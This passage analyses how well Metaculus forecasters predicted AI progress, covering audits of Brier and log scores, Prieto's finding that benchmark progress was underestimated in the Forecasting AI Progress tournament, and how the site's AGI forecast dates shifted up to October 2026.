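If ten earlier questions had resolved, three of them as yes, the rule gives 4/12, or 33%. Grilo applied it to each question using the questions in the same category that had already resolved. The rule scored 0.248 on AI and 0.247 on all subjects, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The Community Prediction scored 0.210 on AI and 0.127 on all subjects, beating the rule by 0.038 and 0.120 respectively.

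The rule was a weak benchmark. Since 34% of the site's binary questions had resolved yes, always answering 34% would have scored 0.224, although a forecaster would have needed to know that figure in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a column on forecasting, still cited the comparison against people who call AI impossible to predict. It gave scores of 0.248 for the rule and 0.160 for the forecasters. The 0.160 was the Metaculus Prediction's score, and the Community Prediction's advantage over the rule was less than half as large.

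Grilo also converted the scores into probabilities. A forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.210 by giving a 54.2% chance to everything that happened and 45.8% to everything that didn't. He doubted that replacing 50% with either figure would usually change a decision. This conversion may understate how useful the forecasts were, because real forecasts vary. A calibrated forecaster who says 70% on some questions and 30% on others also averages 0.21, and that difference in probability would change many decisions.

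### Metaculus's reply

Metaculus published *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* on 30 May 2023. Its staff gathered the resolved questions from four AI categories. The set had 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 continuous questions, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 users. The staff averaged each score over the life of the question, so their figures include late forecasts that Dillon's method excluded.

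| Measure | Baseline | Community Prediction | Improvement on baseline | Metaculus Prediction | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 binary questions | 0.250 | 0.207 | 17% | 0.182 | 27% |
| CRPS, 88 continuous questions | 0.172 | 0.096 | 44% | 0.103 | 40% |

Each improvement in the table is the fall in score divided by the baseline score. Metaculus instead divided by the Community Prediction's score, reporting that the 50% baseline was 19% worse and random guessing 57% worse. Those percentages fit a Community Prediction score of 0.21. The correct figures for a score of 0.207 are 21% and 61%, so the error made the crowd look slightly worse than it was.

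The continuous result and Dillon's can both be true. A crowd can beat the uniform baseline by 44% even when 14 of 16 results fall outside its middle range, because a narrow miss adds little to the CRPS and the baseline is very easy to beat. Suppose the record on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 is 57. The record can't go down, so a forecaster who looks it up can rule out everything below 57. If they spread their probability evenly from 57 to 70 and the result is 60, their CRPS will be 0.020, which is 78% better than the uniform baseline's 0.093.

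Metaculus resampled its continuous questions to see how much luck could have affected the score. It estimated a less than 0.1% chance that the crowd would do as badly as the uniform baseline, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result. The resampling doesn't show how much better the crowd did than someone who just extended the latest trend, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

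### The "near chance" dispute

Another user asked Raveh what he meant by "chance". He answered that he learned no more from the AGI forecasts than from a coin toss between two periods. Metaculus addressed the broader claim that its binary AI forecasts were "near chance".

Taken literally, that claim is wrong. If the crowd always said 30% or 70% and each event were a coin toss, every question would score either 0.09 or 0.49 with equal probability, and the expected average would be 0.29. The standard error over 64 independent questions would be 0.025, so the actual score of 0.207 would be more than three standard errors better than chance.

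A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss, because forecasters can beat 0.25 just by knowing that most proposed developments don't happen on time. In the category that Grilo examined in March, 36.5% of the binary questions had resolved yes, so someone who forecast 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232. The Community Prediction scored 0.230 by his calculation and 0.237 by Metaculus's. As with Dillon's 41 questions, it did about as well as a person who knew only the overall frequency. Forecasters couldn't have known that frequency in advance, which makes the comparison unfair to them, but it gives no sign of much skill at telling one AI question from another.

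Metaculus objected that the score of 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of its AI questions. In April, Grilo counted 46 resolved binary questions in the category behind that score and 64 across all the AI categories, so the subset was about 72% of the total. Metaculus was right to prefer the larger set, and Grilo had warned in March that there were other AI categories. But the larger set's better average depends heavily on the other 18 questions, for which Grilo's averages imply a score of about 0.15.

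Metaculus cited the difficulty of AI questions and also simulated the 64 questions, assuming that each average Community Prediction was exactly right. The simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, though that alone doesn't show that the crowd did as well as was possible on these questions.

To tell whether poor scores reflect hard questions or weak forecasting, one needs scores from other forecasters on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* later made the related point that scores have an absolute meaning when they include groups whose abilities people already understand, such as the general public or CIA analysts. None of the three audits included such a group.

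The nearest substitute is the Metaculus Prediction, which used the same users' forecasts and scored 0.182 on the same questions. If that score is genuine, those forecasts contained enough information to improve on the Community Prediction, and the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain its score of 0.207.

This argument works only if Metaculus computed the weighted aggregate live, without knowledge of later results. The track record page also listed a "postdiction", which is what the current algorithm would have predicted at a question's close if it and its calibration data had existed then. The postdiction could use data from questions that resolved later. People had confused the two before, and a claim that the algorithm beat the crowd's median by 24% on binary questions was actually based on the postdiction. For the AI category in March 2023, the page gave 0.168 for the Metaculus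 Prediction and 0.146 for the postdiction.

Metaculus did not explain in its reply how it computed the 0.182, and the published figures do not agree. In April, Grilo had taken a score of 0.160 for 64 AI questions from the track record page. The Metaculus Prediction's score in the "artificial intelligence" category had risen from 0.168 in March to 0.175 in April, apparently with 46 questions both times. Scores on old questions should change only if somebody changes the set of questions, the scoring or the forecasts.

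The scores on the one AI question with a forecast scored three years ahead are harder to explain. The Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.292, which means it gave about 46% to what eventually happened. The Metaculus Prediction's score was 0.007, which means it gave about 92%. Extremising would have pushed the 46% lower, so the difference must have come from how the Metaculus algorithm weighted and calibrated users, or from information that it did not have at the time.

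Results on other subjects give more reason for caution. In an earlier comparison of binary questions from July 2018 onwards, the Community Prediction did better than the Metaculus Prediction, scoring 0.147 against 0.156 (lower is better). The Metaculus Prediction may really have been better on AI, but 0.207 is the safer estimate of how well the site did.

Nearly all of these calculations treat the questions as independent, but AI questions are correlated. A new kind of model can break several records within months, and a shortage of chips can delay many projects at once. Dillon accepted that his 2.5% was probably too low for this reason. Correlation also weakens Metaculus's case. If its 64 questions contained only as much information as 16 independent ones, the standard error in the coin-toss example would double to 0.05, and luck would produce a score of 0.207 or better about one time in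 twenty.

Unresolved questions are another gap in the evidence. A man who wrote many of the overdue AI questions told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 of them within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. Forty more questions would have enlarged Dillon's sample of 64 by more than 60%, and it is hard to guess which way they would have moved the results. People notice breakthroughs, so questions may get resolved promptly when the answer is yes and stay open when it is no. In that case the crowd was even more over-eager in 2021 than it appears from the count of 11 developments out of 41. But if the delay came from the work of finding obscure benchmark results, some of the missing answers may have been successes.

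Three Metaculus staff members wrote the reply, the month after Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant. A reader noted that Metaculus had an obvious interest in the result and asked for the data and analysis. Mühlbacher directed the reader to the site's data interface. He said the code was part of a larger unfinished project and offered to send it privately or clean it up for release.

The scores do not look slanted. Grilo had reported 0.210 for the Community Prediction, close to Metaculus's 0.207, and a better score for Metaculus's algorithm than Metaculus itself reported. But his April figures came from Metaculus's own track record page, so they are not an independent check on the underlying data. Metaculus's stake in the results shows more in how it presented them. It relied on baselines that were easy to beat and called 46 of the 64 questions a small subset.

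The audits could not settle Raveh's original complaint, which was about AGI. The resolved questions covered topics as varied as funding for AI companies, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus itself warned that a good record across all of them would not guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question. Forecasters could predict next quarter's benchmark results well and still have little idea when the first general AI system will arrive.

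## The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

The Forecasting AI Progress tournament was a better test than the audits, which scored whichever AI questions had resolved. Many of those questions resolved sooner if progress was fast. Metaculus wrote a set of questions for the tournament, mostly asking for numbers on fixed dates, and paid the best forecasters.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and the tournament opened in December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. The announcement *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* called it a proof of concept for assigning probabilities to key questions about the future of AI. Metaculus planned to collect a very large set of forecasts covering many time spans, learn how best to combine them, and use the results to map AI's future.

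### Rounds, prizes and rules

The tournament had three rounds, which Metaculus named after ideas from statistics and machine learning.

| Round | Time from opening to answer | Total prizes | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | 6 months | $7,000 | $2,200 |
| Hill Climbing | 12 months | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| Deep Learning | 24 months | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| All three combined | – | $20,000 | $7,500 |

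Each row had five winners, so one person who came first in everything would have received $15,200. The other $6,500 was for an essay contest. Metaculus's *Forecasting AI Progress* lists six advisory board members. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Metaculus co-founder Max Wainwright were then at OpenAI. The others were Joscha Bach of the AI Foundation, Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford University's AI Index.

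Metaculus gave entrants two months to forecast in each round. They earned points for accuracy and for beating the crowd, averaged over the time a question was open. In the first round, forecasting closed about four months before the answers were known, and in the third, about 22 months before, so nobody could improve a score by following the news in the last few weeks before an answer.

Entrants had to forecast every question in a round to win a prize, and few did. Metaculus' *Contests* ranks 76 people in the Deep Learning round, of whom 25 answered all 26 scored questions and 30 answered only one. Metaculus ranks 94 people in the Hill Climbing round, of whom 20 answered all 24. Of the top hundred people on Metaculus' overall leaderboard, 15 answered 75 questions, the most anyone answered. A few dozen committed forecasters therefore supplied much of the data.

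Some of the tournament's questions would resolve too late to affect the rankings, but entrants had to answer them to qualify for prizes. In a notice about these questions, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Metaculus said they might be the most important ones for understanding the future of AI. Metaculus wanted to compare accuracy over different time spans, and the requirement ensured that it would have long-range forecasts from its most active entrants. But the requirement gave them no financial reason to think hard about those forecasts, since a careless answer wouldn't reduce their winnings.

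The cut-off for prizes seems to have moved. Metaculus told entrants in its *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* that questions running past about mid-February 2022 would not count, which would have excluded the two-year questions from the prize meant for them. But the Deep Learning leaderboard has scores for 26 questions, and the tournament's official end date is 1 May 2023, by which time answers to the two-year questions were available.

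### Four kinds of question

Prieto sorted the questions into four categories. Benchmark questions were about the best result that would be achieved by a given date on a standard test such as Cityscapes, in which programs label every pixel in photographs of streets. Questions about computing power covered, for example, the total speed of the machines in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Bibliometric questions were about how many papers on a branch of machine learning researchers would post online before a set date. Economic questions covered the stock market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

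Published counts of the tournament's questions differ. Metaculus gives 90 on the tournament's page, while its older contest list gives 29, 29 and 30 for the three rounds, a total of 88, and 81 for the combined prize. Prieto counted 111. Elsewhere, Metaculus lists 51, 34 and 31 questions for the three rounds, a total of 116, but its page for the first round dates that round to April 2020, eight months before the tournament began.

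None of these totals matches Prieto's. The mismatch may come from different ways of counting long-range questions, ambiguous questions and questions that Metaculus added to a round later. Prieto's set includes long-range questions, since he gives horizons from six months to more than six years. The discrepancy doesn't affect his scores, which come from the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, but it makes the share of questions still outstanding uncertain. By his count, it was 42 of 111, or 38%.

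### Testing for bias

Prieto published his analysis on Open Philanthropy's site in July 2023, though he said that the conclusions were his own and that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. He examined the Metaculus Prediction, the platform's weighted aggregate, as it stood when each question closed, so his findings don't necessarily apply to the Community Prediction.

To test for bias, he looked at where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to a result at or below x, and y is the actual result, then

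u = F(y)

is the share of the probability at or below what happened. On the Cityscapes question for January 2022, the median forecast was 83.41 and the result was 84.40. The forecast had put 89% of its probability below that result, so u was 0.89.

If the forecasts are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One result in ten should fall below the 10th percentile of its distribution, one in ten between the 10th and 20th, and so on. More formally, let F⁻¹(t) be the value with a share t of the probability below it. Then

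P(u ≤ t) = P(y ≤ F⁻¹(t)) = t

for every t between 0 and 1, which is the definition of a uniform distribution. A crowd that underestimates progress will see results land high in its distributions, so the values of u will bunch near 1. If it overestimates progress, they will bunch near 0. If it is overconfident but has no bias in either direction, there will be too many at both ends.

Prieto reversed the scale for measures on which lower numbers mean faster progress, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. If 8% of the probability lay below the result, he counted it as 0.92 instead of 0.08.

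Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias. He used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative frequencies and those expected from a uniform distribution. With 69 results, the gap must be at least about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level. The test would probably have missed a bias that put 60% of the results above the crowd's median instead of 50%.

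Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose that half of the questions are about benchmarks and that their values of u have density 2u, so they lean towards 1 and average 0.67. The other half, about computing power, have density 2(1 − u) and average 0.33. Pooled together, their density is

½ × 2u + ½ × 2(1 − u) = 1

which is perfectly uniform, even though the crowd is biased on every question.

Something like this seems to have happened. When Prieto separated the categories, he found that the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power or papers, and it overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. In a regression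 comparing the other three categories with benchmarks, each difference was significant at the 1% level.

Those tests treat the questions as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Several questions about computing power depended on the price of graphics chips. In the discussion of his analysis, Prieto attributed the biggest misses in that category to price spikes, which he thought came from supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both causes were temporary and would have affected all of those questions at once.

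Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked how likely it was that the benchmark bias was a statistical accident. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress. He was less sure that the bias would continue, because forecasters might have learned from the experience, as he had. In August 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether the Community Prediction would keep underestimating benchmark progress. Forecasters predicted the average value of u on later questions, where an average above 0.5 would mean that the bias had persisted.

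A later survey of different people suggests that the bias is not universal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. It described the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040. People with that outlook may have been less likely to underestimate progress than Metaculus users were in early 2021.

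### How accurate were the forecasts?

The average log score when the questions closed was 0.701. A uniform guess scores zero, and the average for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Prieto concluded that the tournament forecasts had narrowly beaten chance and done worse than the site's usual forecasts despite the prize money.

He explained that with a base-2 logarithm, the score is the number of bits of information that a forecast adds to a uniform guess. An average of 0.701 therefore means that the forecasts typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times the probability density of a uniform guess, compared with 4.5 times for the site as a whole. The median score in the tournament was higher, at 0.868, because some very poor forecasts lowered the average. The middle half of the scores ran from −0.165 to 1.502.

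About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, meaning they beat a uniform guess. Mühlbacher pointed out that even a perfect forecast can fail this test quite often. The sum of two dice has eleven possible values, so a uniform guess gives each a probability of about 9%. The true probability is higher than that only for sums from 5 to 9, which come up two-thirds of the time, so someone who knew the exact odds would beat the uniform guess on only 67% of rolls. They would still score higher on average, though only by about 0.19 per roll on a base-2 log score, because their gains and losses are about the same size and the gains come twice as often.

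Prieto accepted the example but drew a different lesson from it. In his view, if a forecaster starts with better information than a uniform distribution, that information should be the baseline. He had assumed that these questions had no better starting point. That assumption seems too generous to the crowd on benchmark questions, where looking up the current record is often enough to beat a uniform guess.

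The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 is also hard to interpret. Mühlbacher objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for Metaculus. Forecasts on other subjects could often draw on news from much closer to resolution. He suggested comparing time-averaged scores, though he expected a similar result. Prieto agreed that the early closing was an important caveat if the usual time between closing and resolution was much shorter than a year.

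The width of a question's range also affects the score. Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly between 57 and 62, and the result falls in that interval. If the question's range is 0 to 100, the forecast scores log₂(20), or 4.3. If the range is 50 to 70, the same forecast scores log₂(4), or 2.0. The forecaster knows as much in both cases, but the difference in scores is larger than the difference between the tournament's average and the site's. Even good forecasters will get low scores on a set of questions with narrow ranges.

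Within the tournament, Prieto found no relationship between the score and the time from a question's closing to its resolution. But his 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, as the size of the figures suggests, the interval includes a drop in score of about 0.7 for each extra year. A drop that large would cancel the average advantage over a uniform guess and account for about half of the gap with the rest of the site. The result is better read as a failure to find an effect than as evidence that two-year forecasts are as good as short ones.

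The score also did not rise with the number of forecasts or forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto thought adding more people to a crowd that size made very little difference. That explanation fits the site's weighted aggregate particularly well, since a forecaster who joined late with a poor record would barely affect it.

He found no common cause for the largest misses, which involved computing power, economic indicators, and benchmarks for text and images. He also didn't think bad luck with timing, such as a paper breaking a record the day before the deadline, explained them. When the crowd expected too much progress, it was often wrong by a wide margin. More than half of the results below the median forecast were also below the 10th percentile, compared with the fifth expected from a calibrated forecast. If about half of all results were below the median,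 more than a quarter were below the 10th percentile. That share is only just small enough to be consistent with the test that found no overall bias.

Overconfidence could also hurt scores on benchmark questions. In one case, researchers broke a record a few days before the question closed and about nine months before it resolved. The Metaculus Prediction settled in a very narrow peak around the new record, while the Community Prediction stayed more spread out. The record then improved again. The final figure was only 6% better than the Metaculus Prediction's median, but the prediction scored −1.09, clearly worse than a uniform guess. The forecasters with the best track records may have reacted most quickly to the news and then assumed that the record wouldn't improve again.

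### The 2019–2020 series

Before the public tournament, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020 on a separate part of its site. The forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. By the time of Prieto's analysis, 34 of the questions had resolved, 23 binary and 11 continuous. Dillon's audit also drew on a separate AI section, so the two sets of results may overlap.

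| | Resolved continuous questions | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 series | 11 | 1.766 |
| Tournament | 69 | 0.701 |

The selected group did much better on continuous questions, and Prieto found no bias in its forecasts. If its scores varied as much as those in the tournament, the average over 11 questions would have a standard error of roughly 0.4. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain a gap of more than one point, although a few very bad scores can distort an average over so few questions.

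A better reason for doubt is that the two groups answered different questions. The questions in the series may have had wider ranges, shorter horizons or steadier trends, and any of these could raise a log score by a point or more. Even if the group was better, its makeup doesn't show whether AI expertise or forecasting experience made the difference. To separate the two effects, Metaculus would have needed scores for each kind of forecaster on the same questions.

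On the binary questions, the group's average score was 0.246. If this score also uses base 2 and gives zero to a 50% forecast, someone who assigned 59% to the actual outcome every time would get the same score. Prieto saw very weak signs that the group was underconfident. His best estimate was that roughly doubling the log odds would have made the forecasts more accurate, turning a 70% forecast into about 85%. The 95% interval just reached the value for perfect calibration, so the group may have needed no correction.

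### Did the questions measure AI progress?

Prieto raised the possibility that the pattern of errors might reflect AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic effects lag behind, but gave several reasons to doubt it.

He thought that most TOP500 supercomputers run numerical simulations rather than train AI models, and that some of the fastest had no graphics chips. A slowdown in supercomputing could therefore coincide with a boom in AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on when the large conferences have their deadlines. The economic questions had a similar weakness, since the share of technology companies in a stock index also depends on interest rates and on how other industries are doing. The crowd could have overestimated these numbers and still been right about the pace of AI research.

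Benchmarks measure AI performance more directly, so the underestimate on benchmark questions is the most relevant of the four results. But benchmarks cover only the tasks researchers have chosen to score, and a record can stand for years if people lose interest in the test. Some commenters complained during the first round that the questions were not very informative. A question about a known benchmark on a known date is easy to resolve, but it may be of little use to a planner who wants to know how AI will affect the economy or public safety.

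Open Philanthropy kept looking for better questions and commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list published in December 2023. Almost all of the tournament's questions had clear answers. The new list included some questions that nobody would be able to resolve and others that were closer to research projects, because these were closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. Its main recommendations were to use the list in forecasting and research work. A companion document discussed why AI might be especially difficult to forecast.

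Timing also limits the results. Entrants made their forecasts in late 2020 and early 2021, and most questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The 42 questions missing from Prieto's analysis could change his findings, particularly for the later period. Some had horizons of more than six years, so they will not resolve before 2027. They will be a valuable test of long-range forecasting, though flawed because no prize depended on them.

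### Did the prizes help?

Nobody can tell from the scores whether the prizes improved the forecasts. Testing that would require a similar group to answer the same questions without prize money. Comparing the tournament with the rest of Metaculus isn't a substitute, because the subject, time horizons and ranges all differed.

The prize rules also gave some entrants a reason to overstate their confidence. Metaculus told entrants that they should expect the highest score by reporting their true beliefs. That is correct for the average score, but only the top five in each category won money. Someone who expected to finish tenth with an honest forecast would win nothing. If they made their distributions much narrower than they believed was right, they might reach the top five or fall to fortieth, where they would also win nothing. The payout rules that Metaculus adopted in 2024 weaken this incentive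 because lower-placed entrants can still win money.

Requiring people to answer every question prevented them from choosing only the easy ones and gave Metaculus forecasts from the same people across many topics, but it also pushed a specialist in image recognition to guess at stock prices. In the Deep Learning round, the four people with the lowest totals had each answered at least 24 of the 26 scored questions. This doesn't prove that the rule attracted poor forecasters, because answering more questions gives people more chances to lose points as well as to gain them. Their answers would still have made a simple average of everyone's forecasts worse, but a weighted average could discount them.

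### The parallel run on Hypermind

Open Philanthropy also gave a contract of $121,124 to Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting company, which was more than the $100,000 that Metaculus had received in 2019. In an interview with ActuIA, *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, co-founder Emile Servan-Schreiber said that Hypermind combines the predictions of many informed people into continuously updated probabilities for clients such as governments, think tanks and large corporations. Open Philanthropy listed the contract's themes as hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic effects, the four areas that Prieto later used to sort the Metaculus questions.

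Hypermind's contest ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021 with 26 questions about AI progress by 2023, according to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* dates the grant to March 2021, after the contest had begun. The Deep Learning round on Metaculus ran from 13 February to 16 April and also had 26 scored questions with a two-year horizon. The two contests probably used the same questions.

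Metaculus barred its entrants from answering the same questions on Hypermind, which kept the two groups of forecasters separate. The parallel run could therefore have supplied a second group's scores on the same questions, which the audits lacked. But Prieto analyzed only the Metaculus forecasts, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two.

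## Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence

The two best-known AI questions on Metaculus ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will be announced. Neither forecast can be scored yet. Both questions opened in 2020 and can stay open until about 2200. By late October 2026, Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the general one.

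### What each question requires

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 without the qualifier "weakly" in its title. The original Metaculus page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving by 2040. A fifth thought the odds would not be even until 2100 or later. The question was meant to narrow that range by tying AGI to established tests.

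| Question | What the system must do | Apparent position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably met, but the contest is defunct |
| Weak | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande | Probably met |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full maths section of a 2015–2020 SAT exam, using only images of the pages | Probably met |
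| Weak | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | No known demonstration |
| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio | Untested |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | No known demonstration |
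| General | Average at least 90% across all tasks in a question-and-answer set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably met |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark with its first answer | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Metaculus wants an adversarial version, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. Winograd tests check whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The Hendrycks set, usually called MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and leading language models have averaged around 90% on it since 2024.

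On each question, a single "unified" system must meet all four criteria. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or identify objects while playing the game. A collection of specialised programs behind one menu would not count. The weak tasks should be easy for a typical college-educated person, but the general tasks need only be possible for some people.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that models had met every weak criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. His list of models included GPT-3, which could not read images, so he was combining the achievements of different systems. Current models can probably meet the three language and maths criteria together, but nobody appears to have published a single system's results on all four.

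Metaculus has also made both questions easier since they opened. The SAT criterion originally excluded systems with ten or more SAT exams in their training data, a limit that a model trained on much of the internet would probably have broken. Metaculus later dropped it. The other question once required at least 75% on every MMLU task as well as a 90% average. The play-money market site Manifold preserves that older version in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, copied in March 2026, include only the average. A model that averages 92% but scores 70% in one subject meets the new MMLU requirement but not the old one, so some early forecasters were predicting a harder achievement.

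Either question can resolve through a public demonstration or a confident, credible statement by a system's developers that it meets the criteria. If people dispute a claim on the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The general question can also resolve by a vote of the same kind of panel. The official date is when somebody first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, which may be well before the question resolves.

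### How the dates have moved

The medians below come from copies of two Metaculus pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from other sites that recorded the forecasts. Forecaster counts suggest the order of the three readings from 2023 or 2024. The dates given for the three earliest readings, the first two from The Decoder and the third from Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, are estimates.

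| Date of reading | Weak question | General question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| About early 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| Probably 2023 | 18 October 2025 | – | Manifold |
| 2023 or 2024 | – | 29 November 2031 | Metaculus |
| 2023 or 2024 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 2023 or 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Metaculus |
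| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus (weak), Metaculus (general) |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
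| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

By far the largest move came early, when the weak median fell by more than sixteen years in about a year. In May 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that played Atari games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm. ChatGPT followed in November. Both are plausible causes of the fall because they bore directly on the criteria. Gato was a step towards a unified system, and ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation. The dates alone can't show how much either one mattered.

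Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved sixteen months later, although AI progress had not obviously slowed. In April 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, moved their own dates earlier because AI systems had improved at programming faster than they expected. Better programming doesn't necessarily help a system learn an Atari game from the screen, so the two groups could have seen the same news and moved their dates in opposite directions.

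The weak median then shifted earlier by almost a year between July and October 2026, and the general median by almost two. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated in late September that AI progress was running at 1.5 times its earlier pace or faster. Reports like this may have influenced forecasters. A change in who was forecasting could also have contributed, because the site's weighting gives the newest 60 or so of 1,800 forecasts about half of the total weight.

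The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In October 2026, the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029 on the weak question and from March 2028 to October 2036 on the general one. The weak question's lower quartile had already passed, so either the crowd gave about a 25% chance that a qualifying system was public and awaiting recognition, or some forecasters had not updated their curves.

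Outdated forecasts are a particular problem here. Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, but only after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is eighteen years for a 180-year question.

### Testing for predictable drift

A forecast can show signs of error before its question resolves. Let pₜ be the probability at time t that an event will happen by some fixed date. If the forecaster uses the available information well, then

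E[pₜ₊₁ | what is known at t] = pₜ

The expected next forecast should equal the current one. A forecaster who says 60% today but expects to say 70% next month should already have moved to 70%. Good forecasts still change, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next change from past ones.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and not to a median date, which normally moves later as long as the event hasn't happened. Suppose an invention that hasn't yet arrived has a 13% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is about five years. If a year passes without the invention, the median wait is still about five years, so the median date is now a year later, even though the forecaster made no mistake. If the invention had arrived, the date would have moved earlier instead, and the two possible shifts balance.

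If F is the original cumulative distribution and nothing has happened by time s, the new median m′ satisfies

F(m′) = F(s) + (1 − F(s))/2 = (1 + F(s))/2

In August 2025, the crowd gave the weak milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation gives about 36% by late July 2026. If the milestone had not arrived by then, the new median should have been where the old curve reached 68%, around the middle of 2029. The actual median was August 2028. This calculation is rough, partly because the old curve already had some probability on dates before August 2025, but it shows that the passage of time without the milestone could account for the median's entire sixteen-month shift.

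A better test is to follow the forecast for one fixed event, such as the weak milestone arriving by 5 June 2030. The same straight-line method puts the crowd's probability at about 65% in the undated copy from 2023 or 2024, 75% in August 2025, 63% in June 2026 and a little over 75% in October 2026, with no steady drift.

The size of the changes can also reveal a problem. Since the final probability must be 0 or 1, the squared changes of a calibrated forecast should add up on average to p₀(1 − p₀) by the time the question resolves, where p₀ is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 65%, that total is 0.23. The squares of the three changes above add up to about 0.05, which is not excessive for a question that is still open. But four readings miss most of the movement between them, so this test would catch only a very unstable forecast.

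The fall from 2042 to 2026 is still only weak evidence of error, though it looks more damaging because the probability of arrival by 2030 must have risen a lot. If the crowd had correctly given very fast progress in language models a 10% chance, and that progress then happened, as things with a 10% chance sometimes do, its dates would have fallen sharply over many months as the evidence came in. One question provides only one history to judge by, and the general question doesn't add much independent evidence because forecasters on both were responding to the same news.

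To show that Metaculus users changed their minds too slowly, an analyst would need many separate questions on which early revisions predicted later ones. Prieto found that the tournament forecasts underestimated benchmark results. That is stronger evidence of a bias than the shift in AGI forecast dates, because it came from many questions with known answers.

### Do related questions agree?

Forecasts on related questions should also be consistent with each other. In October 2026, Metaculus users gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would belong to a government project. If the categories don't overlap, that leaves 2% for universities, charities and everyone else, which may seem low but is coherent.

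The main dates are less consistent with each other. The crowd estimates that superintelligence will arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI. Given its weak AGI date, that would be January 2030, ten months before its date for the first general system. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, so the inconsistency may come partly from comparing different groups.

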